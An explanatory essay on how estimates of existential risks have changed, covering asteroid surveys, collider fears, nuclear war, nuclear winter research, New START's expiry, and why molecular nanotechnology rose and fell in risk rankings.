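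In December 2004 astronomers calculated that the asteroid Apophis, which is nearly 300 m across, had a non-negligible chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. Further observations ruled out an impact that year.

For the whole population the arithmetic is short. An asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, so the chance in any given century is 100 ÷ 500,000, or 1 in 5,000. If astronomers have found 95% of these asteroids and none of them will hit the Earth in the next hundred years, only the other 5% can still cause a surprise:

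*residual risk = 1/5,000 × 5% = 1 in 100,000 per century*

Both inputs are uncertain, but not enough to change the conclusion. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný and colleagues, 2024) puts the average interval between such impacts at about 640,000 years, which would lower the starting figure to 1 in 6,400. *NEOMOD 2* (2023), an earlier version of the same model, estimates that the catalogue was between 87% and 95% complete as of October 2022. With 87% completeness and the older impact rate, the residual risk would be about 1 in 38,000.

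Even the total number of large asteroids is somewhat uncertain, because telescopes record brightness and a big dark asteroid can look as bright as a small pale one. *NEOMOD 3* corrects for this and estimates that there are 830 asteroids over a kilometre wide, give or take 60, whereas NASA's figures imply 924.

The calculation also assumes that the undiscovered asteroids are no more dangerous than those already found. Surveys have often missed them because their orbits keep them faint or close to the Sun as seen from Earth. The National Research Council warned that its models of asteroid orbits become much less reliable once a survey passes 90% completeness.

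Comets on very long orbits are a bigger gap, since they can appear with only months or a few years of warning and no planned survey could catalogue them all. The council put them at no more than about 1% of the original danger, which would add at most about 1 in 500,000 per century, a fifth of the remaining asteroid risk. But in 1993 Morrison and colleagues had said only that comets probably struck less than a quarter as often as asteroids of the same energy. If the true share were close to a quarter, comets would now be several times more dangerous than the remaining large asteroids, and the survey would have reduced the total risk by less than the simple sum suggests.

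Estimates of average deaths follow much the same pattern. Boslough, Brown and Harris (2015), in *Updated Population and Risk Assessment for Airbursts from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)*, calculated an average of 1,427 deaths a year before the survey and 145 with the catalogue as it stood in August 2014. They didn't trust either number in absolute terms, but thought the comparison useful. They had also raised the pre-survey figure by about 5% after concluding that small asteroids that explode in the air are more common and more destructive than people had assumed. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid Detection* cites two similar estimates, a 2003 NASA forecast of about 150 deaths a year by 2008 and a 2010 National Research Council figure of 91.

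The expected rate of impacts by objects over 140 m has stayed much the same for decades, but the share of those impacts that could come as a surprise has shrunk. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of five million asteroids over 150 years, in which three hit the Earth. Scaled to the real population of about 22,800, that is one impact about every 11,000 years. This rate rests on so few hits that a fourth would have raised it by a third. Still, it is within a factor of two of an estimate from 1958, when astronomers knew of very few near-Earth asteroids.

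### What the survey did for the rankings

Asteroids are the clearest case of evidence lowering an absolute estimate, but they ranked low before astronomers had surveyed most of the dangerous objects. In 2002 Nick Bostrom put them tenth of eleven and wrote that astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of these objects. Impacts large enough to cause an existential catastrophe were already known to be very rare.

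A one-kilometre asteroid would cause a global catastrophe but almost certainly not human extinction. Morrison and colleagues thought an impact near their threshold would probably destabilise civilisation but would not threaten the species. Bostrom supposed that extinction would probably require an object 3 to 10 km wide. According to the National Research Council, a 10 km object hits Earth about once every 100 million years, a chance of about 1 in a million per century.

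By 1992, astronomers had found nearly all the asteroids over 5 km wide. Morrison and colleagues could already say that no asteroid on an Earth-crossing orbit could cause a mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs, although a large comet still might. The survey after 1998 therefore removed much of the risk of mass death but less of the risk of extinction.

Smaller asteroids remain a practical problem, since one over 140 m across could devastate a region. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects above that size by 2020, but in August 2025 NASA counted 11,373 found and estimated that about 14,000 remained. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began a ten-year survey in the summer of 2026. In its *Newsletter July 2026* (2026), ESA's NEO Coordination Centre expected the survey to quickly increase the number of known near-Earth objects of all sizes, then 41,958.

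If astronomers find an asteroid on a collision course, people may be able to reduce the risk by deflecting it. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid moon about 150 m across. Nugent and colleagues report that the collision changed the moon's speed by 2.6 mm per second. Over years or decades, a change of that size could make an asteroid miss Earth. However, an asteroid a kilometre wide has about 300 times that moon's volume, so a similar spacecraft would change its speed far less.

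Physicists answered another old worry by argument, without a survey. In 1999, before a new collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, and again before the Large Hadron Collider started near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that the experiments might destroy the world. A collision might create a tiny black hole or a "strangelet" (a hypothetical form of nuclear matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself), or it might shift empty space into a lower-energy state, destroying everything as the change spread. Reviewers at both laboratories replied that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. Bostrom found this reassuring but pointed out that something other than energy density might matter. One possibility is speed, because whatever a cosmic ray creates tends to fly straight out of the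 Earth, while a collider's products could be slow enough to stay. In 2008 physicists answered that objection by pointing out that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop fast particles and have also survived.

### Nuclear war and the fall in warheads

There is no long record of nuclear wars from which to estimate the risk of another. During the Cold War, nuclear war was the obvious candidate for the end of humanity. It was also the first human-made danger that, as Bostrom wrote, combined a substantial probability with consequences that might be permanent. Well-informed people thought that a war between the United States and the Soviet Union was a real possibility and that nobody might survive it. The weapons were ready to fire, so the only doubts were whether anyone would use them and what would follow.

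The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and had fallen to roughly 12,000 by 2025. This reduced the danger itself, because a war fought with a sixth of the weapons can burn fewer cities. But the risk probably fell by less than the number of warheads did. The world has far fewer large cities than it had warheads in 1986, and an attacker who runs out of cities gains little from more bombs. A smaller arsenal also does not necessarily make war less likely, since a false alarm or a crisis that gets out of hand can start a war whether each side has 2,000 warheads or 20,000.

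The reductions are also reversible. Bostrom noted in 2002 that the world had about 2,000 tons of plutonium, ten times as much as was in its warheads, and that future arms races between other countries might produce larger arsenals than those of the Cold War. He counted a large nuclear war as an existential risk because nobody could rule out that it would kill everyone. Even if some people survived, civilisation might collapse, and he thought it unclear how well humans could avoid extinction in stone-age conditions. He did not count a smaller war, such as one between India and Pakistan, as an existential risk.

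The chance of a nuclear war and the chance that it would cause human extinction need separate estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' medians imply that about 1 nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, while the nuclear specialists' medians imply about 1 in 15. The specialists thought a catastrophe was twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but nearly four times as likely to end in extinction if it happened.

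### Soot, cooling and famine

The blast, fire and radiation from a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, mostly in and around the countries fighting it. The main way it could threaten everyone else is through nuclear winter. Burning cities produce soot. If the fires are fierce enough, the rising air carries the soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out within days or weeks. There it absorbs sunlight, warms, rises further and spreads around the world. The surface becomes colder, darker and drier for years, and crops fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

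An asteroid impact does its worst damage in much the same way as a nuclear war, by cooling the climate, though with dust instead of soot. Morrison and colleagues expected an impact near their threshold to cause a climate shock somewhat like those calculated for nuclear winter, and to starve more than a quarter of humanity without threatening the species. This is one reason to think that cooling could cause mass famine without coming close to causing human extinction. It isn't proof, because a large war might put more soot into the atmosphere than such an impact would put dust, and soot can stay there longer.

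Estimates of how much a nuclear war would cool the climate fell and then rose again. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that a large war could bring freezing temperatures to the interiors of continents even in summer. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model that took better account of winds and oceans, and found a milder effect, closer to autumn than to winter. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and assumed that a war between the United States and Russia would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. They found an average global cooling of 7 to 8°C, more than in the last ice age, that lasted for years.

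In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues used models of crops and fisheries to study how the colder climates after a nuclear war would affect food supplies. They estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. These estimates depend heavily on how people respond. The team assumed that international trade in food would stop, which would worsen shortages in countries that import most of their food. Even so, more than a billion people would survive the larger war, many of them in places such as Australia that could still grow enough.

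Modellers disagree mostly about the first steps, the fires and the smoke. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a burning city in detail as part of a study of a war between India and Pakistan, and found that most of the soot stayed too low to have much effect on the climate. Robock and his colleagues objected that the team had chosen an area with too little to burn for a firestorm to develop. Two years later, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory varied the amount of fuel and found that the smoke was short-lived when fuel was sparse but lasted in the stratosphere when it was dense. The effect on the climate therefore depends heavily on how much flammable material a modern city contains and how much of it would burn, which nobody has measured well. These studies also concern a regional war, so they are less informative about an exchange between the United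 States and Russia, with larger weapons and many more targets.

In 2025 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the whole chain, from the choice of targets and the fuel in cities to the effects on food and society. It described large uncertainties at almost every stage, called for better data and models, and did not estimate the number of deaths. The United Nations has appointed its own scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which is due to report in 2027. After forty years of research, an assessor can still believe in anything from modest cooling to the deaths of most of humanity. But even in the most pessimistic of these studies, many people survive. Predicting extinction or a permanent collapse requires further assumptions about how the survivors would live, and there is hardly any research on that.

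### Why Ord thought the risk had risen

In 2024 Toby Ord likewise explained that he had kept his estimate of the risk from nuclear war low partly because there was no known scientific route from an all-out war to extinction with the arsenals of the time. He also knew of no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. But he thought the risk had risen since he wrote his book, for three reasons.

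Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to war. Ord pointed to calls for a no-fly zone, which could have immediately led to fighting between American and Russian forces, and to the threats and heightened readiness on both sides. In his book, he had called a war between great powers in the coming decade "almost unthinkable". He did not think the crisis was as dangerous as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and by 2024 the tension had eased from its peak.

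Ord's second reason was the likely end of arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, was due to expire in February 2026, and the two countries were not inclined to negotiate another. He thought stockpiles would most likely grow for the first time since 1986. Larger stockpiles would matter to his argument about extinction as well as to the chance of war, because even if there is no known route to extinction with current arsenals, there might be one with much larger ones.

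Ord also pointed to a loss of funding. The MacArthur Foundation had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, and some of that work had helped persuade the US government to create New START. The foundation then withdrew, and experts had to leave the field. This is the weakest of Ord's reasons for thinking the risk had risen, because losing a funder doesn't itself start a war and he didn't estimate how much it mattered. It is better evidence that funders were paying less attention to nuclear war while, by Ord's account, the danger was growing, which makes funding a poor guide to the size of a risk.

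### New START expires

Ord was right about the treaty. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each. The two governments extended it for five years in February 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing the main limits for another year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the offer did not include verification. Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

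For the first time in decades, no legally binding limit applied to the two largest nuclear arsenals. That did not lead to an immediate build-up. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. Trump said he wanted a better treaty. His officials wanted it to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones that New START had left out, and to address the rapid growth of China's arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks at that stage, arguing that Russia and the United States should make cuts first.

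The United States and Russia hold nearly 90% of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. The treaty limited only their deployed strategic warheads, which were less than a third of what the two countries owned. Many of the rest are in storage, so either side could put more warheads on its missiles without making new ones, and the world total would not reflect the increase. Thomas DiNanno, an American official, mentioned this reserve capacity in a speech the day after the treaty expired. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American side in the original negotiations, warned the Senate that Russia might be able to load its missiles faster. China is the clearest case of actual growth, but its arsenal of about 600 warheads in 2025 was still a small fraction of either the American or the Russian one.

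After New START expired in February 2026, the United Nations warned that the risk of nuclear use was at its highest in decades (Sobhan, 2026, *New START*). The warning concerns the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon. It can be correct even if a nuclear war, if one occurred, would be no more likely than before to cause human extinction. Nothing that happened that month affects whether soot from burning cities would reach the stratosphere.

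The estimated chance of nuclear war fell when the Cold War ended and rose again after 2022. Political events explain these changes better than any research finding does, and assessors cited them as their reasons. Nuclear war's place in the rankings is harder to explain. It was second on Bostrom's list in 2002 but fifth in the Oxford survey of 2008, below AI and engineered pandemics. New evidence about the consequences does not seem to explain the drop, since the main new study, by Robock, found a longer and deeper nuclear winter than most scientists had expected. Cuts to arsenals hardly explain it either, since the steepest came in the 1990s. However, the assessors had changed. Bostrom, a philosopher, drew up the 2002 list alone, while the 2008 figures came from people at the Oxford conference, where even the nuclear specialists had played down the risk of extinction.

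## Why nanotechnology ranked first around 2000

In 2002 Nick Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology above nuclear war, although nuclear weapons had existed for more than half a century and nobody had built the machines that worried him most. He relied on a proposal by the American engineer Eric Drexler and on arguments about how people would behave if Drexler was right.

### How molecular nanotechnology would work

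Drexler described the idea for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out much of the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Factories normally cut, melt or mix their materials, which moves enormous numbers of atoms at once. Drexler wanted machines that would hold single molecules and press them together so that each one bonded exactly where the design required. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, already do something similar when they join amino acids in the order specified by genetic instructions.

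Drexler expected engineers to start by designing proteins that fold into simple machine parts. They would use those to build parts from tougher materials, and use each generation of tools to make the next. The goal was an "assembler", which Bostrom defined as a device that can build a large range of three-dimensional structures to atomic precision, given a detailed design, raw chemicals and energy.

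One assembler would be almost useless. Even if it placed a million atoms a second, it would need about 1.6 billion years to build a gram of diamond. But an assembler is itself a structure made of atoms, so it could build another assembler. Drexler imagined a self-copying machine, or replicator, of about a billion atoms. At a million atoms a second, it would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Then both machines would start copying, and after *n* rounds there would be 2ⁿ of them:

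| Time | Doublings | Replicators | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0.00000000000002 g |
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | about 1 milligram |
| 18 hours 20 minutes | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | about 1.5 tonnes |
| 29 hours 27 minutes | 106 | 8 × 10³¹ | about 1.6 trillion tonnes |

The last figure is more than the dry weight of all life on Earth. Real replicators would be slower, since they would use up nearby materials and have to travel to find more. They would also give off heat. In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated that replicators would need about 20 months to eat the living world if they warmed the planet by only about 4°C, and that faster ones would be easier to detect because they ran hotter. That is much slower than the table suggests, but still very fast for a disaster that could kill everyone.

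### Accident, attack and arms race

People who worried about nanotechnology saw three dangers. In the grey goo scenario, a replicator escapes by accident and keeps copying itself, using living things as raw material. In the second scenario, somebody builds and releases such a machine on purpose. Bostrom imagined robots the size of bacteria that could eat the biosphere, poison it, burn it or block out the sunlight. The third danger is an arms race between states, which doesn't require anyone to want human extinction or to release a replicator. A factory that can copy itself can also make missiles or drones faster than any ordinary industry could.

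Bostrom listed nanotechnology accidents separately, in sixth place, but combined deliberate release and the arms race in his first-place entry, "deliberate misuse". His paper doesn't show whether either danger alone would have ranked above nuclear war.

### Bostrom's case for putting misuse first

Bostrom thought attack would be easier than defence, because a destructive replicator only has to survive and copy itself in nature. A defender would need something like an immune system for the whole planet, able to recognise and destroy every dangerous design. Drexler had called this an "active shield". Bostrom expected people to be able to build the weapon well before the shield, leaving a period when the only protection was to keep assemblers out of the wrong hands.

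Bostrom argued that replicators would be hard to control because making them would require neither rare radioactive isotopes nor large plants that inspectors could easily identify. He described a case in which a leading laboratory builds the first assembler after most of the research has appeared in open journals. Other laboratories are close behind, and designs for dangerous replicators are perhaps already on the internet. He wrote that the technology would then soon reach rogue states and hate groups, and perhaps eventually "lone psychopaths". Few people could start a nuclear war, but if a million people had access to assemblers, one who wished to destroy the world would be enough. Because of this risk, Bostrom argued that countries should be prepared, as a last resort, to use force against a state that developed assemblers and refused to regulate them.

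Bostrom's argument about states came from a paper that Mark Gubrud, an arms control researcher, had given at a nanotechnology conference. Gubrud expected nanotechnology to create two kinds of instability, both worse than with nuclear weapons. In arms race instability, each side has a strong reason to keep building. If two rivals' weapons factories double in number every week, a country that starts three weeks late has only an eighth of its rival's capacity, so neither can safely wait. In crisis instability, each side has a strong reason to strike first. Bostrom described the likely result as a massive build-up that continues until a crisis sets off a war. He was not reassured that people could see this coming, since they had also predicted the nuclear arms race.

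The argument is stronger on why a nanotechnology war might start than on why it would kill everyone. Bostrom wrote only that such a war could cause "global terminal destruction". He discussed what might happen to the survivors of a nuclear war, but did not do the same for a nanotechnology war.

Accidents ranked lower because engineers could do a lot to prevent them. They could avoid self-replication altogether, keep replicators in sealed containers, make them depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature, or design them so that almost any copying error would stop them working. None of these precautions helps against someone who wants the replicator to spread. Bostrom added that military pressure might lead people to skip the precautions. He pointed out that engineers can build safe nuclear reactors, but states had also built nuclear arsenals and kept them on hair-trigger alert.

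### Bill Joy's warning

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the best-known warning of the time in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. In this long essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference and heard him predict that humans would become robots or merge with them.

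Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, "but one bot can become many." He also argued, as Bostrom would a year later, that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas small groups or even individuals might use the new technologies with knowledge alone. He called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

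Joy's fear of robots also depended partly on his expectations for nanoscale engineering. He had believed that computers would stop improving at their usual rate in about 2010. Progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as components, persuaded him that they could keep improving at that rate for another 30 years, long enough to make intelligent robots possible.

Most of the criticism of Joy was directed at his call for researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. At a public discussion at Stanford that April, organised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, Joy was almost alone in opposing the new technologies. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the historian Paul Duguid replied that Joy had left out how society shapes and restrains technologies as they develop. Some readers had been worried for longer than Joy had. Another reply, *Why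 the future needs Bill Joy*, describes how its author was "seriously depressed for many months" about grey goo after reading Drexler's book.

Many people who had never heard of Drexler learned of the danger from Joy's essay. But the essay wasn't independent support for Bostrom's ranking, since Bostrom cited it and thanked Joy for discussions that had improved his paper.

### Yudkowsky and the race to build AI first

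Some members of the Extropians mailing list, an online forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits, thought the threat was especially close. Yet Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, described the group as wanting to develop every kind of technology as fast as possible. Its members included Bostrom, Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a self-taught teenager, who later became one of the best-known people warning about AI.

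In the late 1990s Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence quickly, and in 1998 he wrote that his main reason was "to beat the nanotechnologists". If nuclear war didn't come first, he wrote, grey goo would "get us a few years later". He saw no point in slowing nanotechnology down, because that would only hand it to Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, a Texas company trying to build assemblers. Billy Brown, another member, replied that he had never found grey goo plausible. He argued that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, so progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead of the rest.

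By January 1999 Yudkowsky was as worried about nanotechnology weapons as about accidents. In a message of 5 January, he wrote that nanotechnology was most likely to kill everyone through grey goo or through a nuclear war provoked by a nanotechnology threat. He thought active shields might stop malfunctioning assemblers but would always lose to military ones. He also expected nuclear deterrence to break down, because a country could develop nanotechnology weapons with less warning and gain more by striking first. A threatened nuclear power might therefore attack before its rival was ready.

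That March he put dates on the race. The member den Otter quoted them in a reply of 25 March 1999:

| Event | Earliest or most optimistic date | Most realistic date |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology war | 2003 | Before 2015 |
| An AI improves itself far beyond human level | 2006 | 2020 |
| A human does the same with the help of nanotechnology | 2025 | 2040 |

If the realistic dates were right, the war would come at least five years before the AI, so humanity would probably lose unless somebody sped up AI development. Waiting for an enhanced human, whom people might find easier to trust, would take even longer.

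Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival, taking into account every cause of extinction, including AI. In another message that week, which Billy Brown quoted, he called how superhuman minds would treat humanity a "fifty-fifty coinflip", and judged all other happy outcomes combined about ten times less likely. If humanity's survival depends almost entirely on winning that coin toss, a 30% chance of survival implies roughly a 60% chance of surviving until such minds exist. That leaves about a 40% chance that nanotechnology, nuclear war or something else destroys humanity first, and about a 30% chance that a hostile AI destroys it. So even while he was urging people to hurry, Yudkowsky's estimates implied that AI was nearly as likely to kill everyone as all the other threats together.

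Yudkowsky accepted the gamble because he thought the alternative was worse. He told den Otter that a superintelligence might be benevolent, but that there was no chance of "the goo deciding not to eat you". In October 1999, he added that nobody could suppress either technology indefinitely, since both would keep getting easier to build until one person could do it alone. People could therefore only influence which came first.

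Yudkowsky's view of the danger itself had also shifted. As early as August, in the thread *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, he wrote that he was worried about "deliberately developed weapons" and not about goo. On 27 November he dismissed grey goo outright, saying that any "half-sane designer" could avoid it. He feared "nanowar" instead. After reading about the origins of the First World War, he had concluded that countries would develop the weapons and then use them. Bostrom later also ranked nanowar above grey goo.

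*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) called nanotechnology the technology "most likely to wipe out the human race". It set 2010 as the target date for AI, with 2005 preferable. Yudkowsky presented 2010 as the probable deadline for building AI before more destructive technologies arrived, and didn't claim it was the most likely date for success. A year later, he moved his forecast for superintelligence forward to about 2008, partly because nanotechnology was progressing faster than he had expected.

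Yudkowsky was an influential member of the list, but not everyone on it shared his dates, and other members were much less alarmed. Den Otter thought Yudkowsky had the two threats the wrong way round, and described nanotechnology as "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people". Brown thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving even without early AI. In October 2000 Eugene Leitl estimated that technologies that could end the world were several decades away.

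Bostrom made a milder version of the same case for AI in 2002. He wrote that getting superintelligence early was desirable because it would help reduce other risks. In particular, it would speed up work on nanotechnology and so shorten the dangerous interval between the first replicators and adequate defences. He thought getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He ranked AI as the fourth most likely cause of a sudden end to humanity, but also saw it as a partial remedy for nanotechnology, which he ranked first.

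In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled that a debate in 1997 or 1998 about whether nanotechnology would favour attack or defence had first made him see that humanity's survival was at risk. Some people in the debate had talked of unbreachable walls of diamond, and he had pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon. By 2008, he thought his mistake had been to keep his plan to build AI as fast as possible and find a new reason for it. He still described nanotechnology as a potentially extinction-level challenge. He has asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person.

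### The Foresight Institute

Bostrom's paper began as a talk at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. Drexler had co-founded the institute in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a note on the institute's website, Bostrom described the paper as an expanded version of the talk that paid particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology, and asked whether it might become a Foresight white paper.

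The technical and policy works Bostrom cited for his two nanotechnology entries were all by Drexler, researchers developing Drexler's ideas, Gubrud, or the Foresight Institute. Gubrud had presented his paper at a Foresight conference, and in January 1999 Yudkowsky had praised it as the only "halfway sane analysis" he had seen. When Bostrom and Yudkowsky agreed that an arms race was a graver danger than an accident, they were both partly agreeing with Gubrud's paper.

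Bostrom was not necessarily telling his hosts what they wanted to hear, since Foresight's supporters hoped that nanotechnology would cure diseases and make goods cheap, and so had some reason to play down its dangers. The setting more likely affected how much scrutiny he faced on whether assemblers would ever exist. People who thought them impossible had little reason to attend, and an audience that took their arrival for granted was unlikely to question it. The setting may also have affected the place he gave to accidents, since the precautions he listed came from Foresight's safety guidelines.

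But the audience in Palo Alto can't be the whole explanation, because nanotechnology weapons still tied for first place seven years later, in the 2008 Oxford survey. That survey was taken at a different kind of meeting, although it also had speakers on molecular manufacturing.

### The evidence behind first place

There was some evidence that machines could work at this scale. Cells showed that molecular machinery could exist and copy itself. Drexler and others had published calculations for particular parts and reactions, and chemists and physicists were learning to handle single atoms. In 1989, researchers at IBM had spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Yudkowsky's first reaction was "We're all going to die" when he heard that physicists at Cornell had used the tip of a microscope to bond a single molecule to a single atom. His message of November 1999 was part of a discussion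 of that news.

These experiments were a very long way from an assembler. Drexler's replicator would have needed about a billion atoms, all in the right places and in working order. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a critical and admittedly selective review of Yudkowsky's old forecasts, quotes an essay in which Yudkowsky explained why he still expected rapid progress. He wrote that laboratories could already make any protein they had a DNA sequence for, and that with about 100 kilobytes of information from the future, they could make a protein that built a device that would provide nanotechnology "overnight". He recalled a chart projecting that people would be able to manipulate materials the size of atoms in about 2035, but he thought recent laboratory work was already ahead of it. He understood Drexler's rough date to be 2013, and his own guess was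 2010 at the latest.

Yudkowsky and Billy Brown disagreed about how hard it would be to design an assembler. If laboratories lacked only the right instructions, one discovery could bring the technology within months, and den Otter quoted Yudkowsky as expecting nearly everything Drexler had described to follow within a year of the first assembler. Brown thought working out the instructions was itself the hard part, in which case the experiments with single atoms were little evidence of when assemblers would arrive. Nobody had designed a complete assembler, so the evidence of the time couldn't show who was right.

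There was even less evidence about the dangers. Nobody could test whether a shield would stop a replicator, because neither existed, and the arms race argument was an analogy with nuclear weapons. Bostrom acknowledged this, listing among the unknowns how much harder it would be to design a reliable defence than a dangerous replicator, how long states could keep the technology under control, and whether superintelligence would arrive first. He wrote that people could "make guesses" about these unknowns and base an estimate on them.

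His case was therefore mostly about what would happen if somebody built an assembler. A reader who doubted that anyone would build one this century could accept everything he wrote about attack, defence and arms races and still think the risk this century was tiny.

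## Why nanotechnology fell down the lists

Nanotechnology weapons still tied for first place in the 2008 Oxford survey, but nanotechnology had almost vanished from the rankings by the early 2020s. The 2023 recalculation cut its estimate by 94%.

Hardly anyone announced a change of mind about nanotechnology. The researcher who compiled Convergence Analysis's 2020 database of estimates wrote at the time that nanotechnology had been among the most prominently discussed existential risks until about 2010, but had been discussed less since then, with little public discussion of why. He found this odd because the few published estimates still put it among the largest risks.

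Without stated reasons, the main evidence is timing. Anything that had persuaded people by 2006 should already have shown up in the 2008 survey.

### The answer to grey goo

In a June 2004 paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", Drexler and Chris Phoenix, the research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. They replaced the self-copying robots of Drexler's 1986 book with simple robot arms inside a larger factory, like those on an assembly line. The Institute of Physics, which published the paper, explained in a press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), that an arm pulled out of the factory would be as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket. It added that the factory would be no more mobile than a desktop printer and could build nothing without purified raw materials.

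A runaway replicator would have to move around, digest living things and carry its own instructions, and nobody would give a factory those abilities by mistake. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" and regretted giving it such a catchy name. He argued that nobody had an incentive to do the difficult engineering, not that it was impossible.

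That argument doesn't cover someone who wants to do harm, and Phoenix and Drexler said so. Phoenix's main worry was that the factories could make ordinary, non-replicating weapons in unprecedented quantities and set off an arms race. The factories could still make more factories, which is why the paper's title includes the word "exponential". Drexler had estimated in *Nanosystems* that such a production system could double in size in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). At that rate, one factory becomes 256 within a day if it has enough power and materials. Mark Gubrud's argument about arms races relies on that kind of growth without requiring grey goo.

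Accidents were never the main reason for nanotechnology's high rank. Bostrom and the respondents to the 2008 survey both rated accidents as a much smaller risk than deliberate attacks. If every respondent had set the risk of an accident to zero, nanotechnology would still have tied with AI.

The paper may also have made the weapons seem less deadly. Bostrom's first-place entry included replicators that somebody releases on purpose. If industry never makes replicators, an attacker must design one from scratch. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) is a short review by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was looking for neglected problems to fund. Its title uses the later name for the factory version of Drexler's idea. The review gave new types of drones and easily produced centrifuges for enriching uranium as especially worrying examples. Such weapons could make wars more likely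 and more destructive, but it is much harder to see how they would kill everyone than how a machine that eats the biosphere would.

### The dispute over feasibility

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could not work. He thought an assembler would need to hold every atom involved in a reaction to control it. Its "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so there would not be room for enough fingers. An atom might also stick to the finger that had carried it.

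Drexler answered Smalley in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003 with three other letters. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) called them "two of nanotechnology's biggest advocates", because Smalley had campaigned for years for a national research programme.

Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules and press them together, and the atoms inside each molecule would stay attached to their neighbours. He noted that enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them couldn't build anything that is unstable in water, and it couldn't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He asked Drexler to describe any other chemistry he had in mind that was as precise as an enzyme's but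 needed no water.

Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and most unwanted reactions would not happen because the molecules involved would never meet. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions could be anything but "a very, very short list".

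By the end, Smalley and Drexler were disagreeing about how long the list was. Only experiments could settle that, and neither man had the results. Smalley offered no calculation to show that the list was short, and Drexler could only refer readers to his own calculations from 1992. In his last letter, Smalley turned to the public's fears. He had just read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and he told Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children".

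In July 2004 the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, written jointly with the Royal Academy of Engineering, called for urgent research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles. Open Philanthropy found that only two of its pages dealt with anything like Drexler's proposal. The report found "no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed journals, and no interest from mainstream science or industry in developing them. It cited the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. This dismissal seems to have been aimed at a "universal assembler" that could make any object, which Drexler said he had never claimed was possible.

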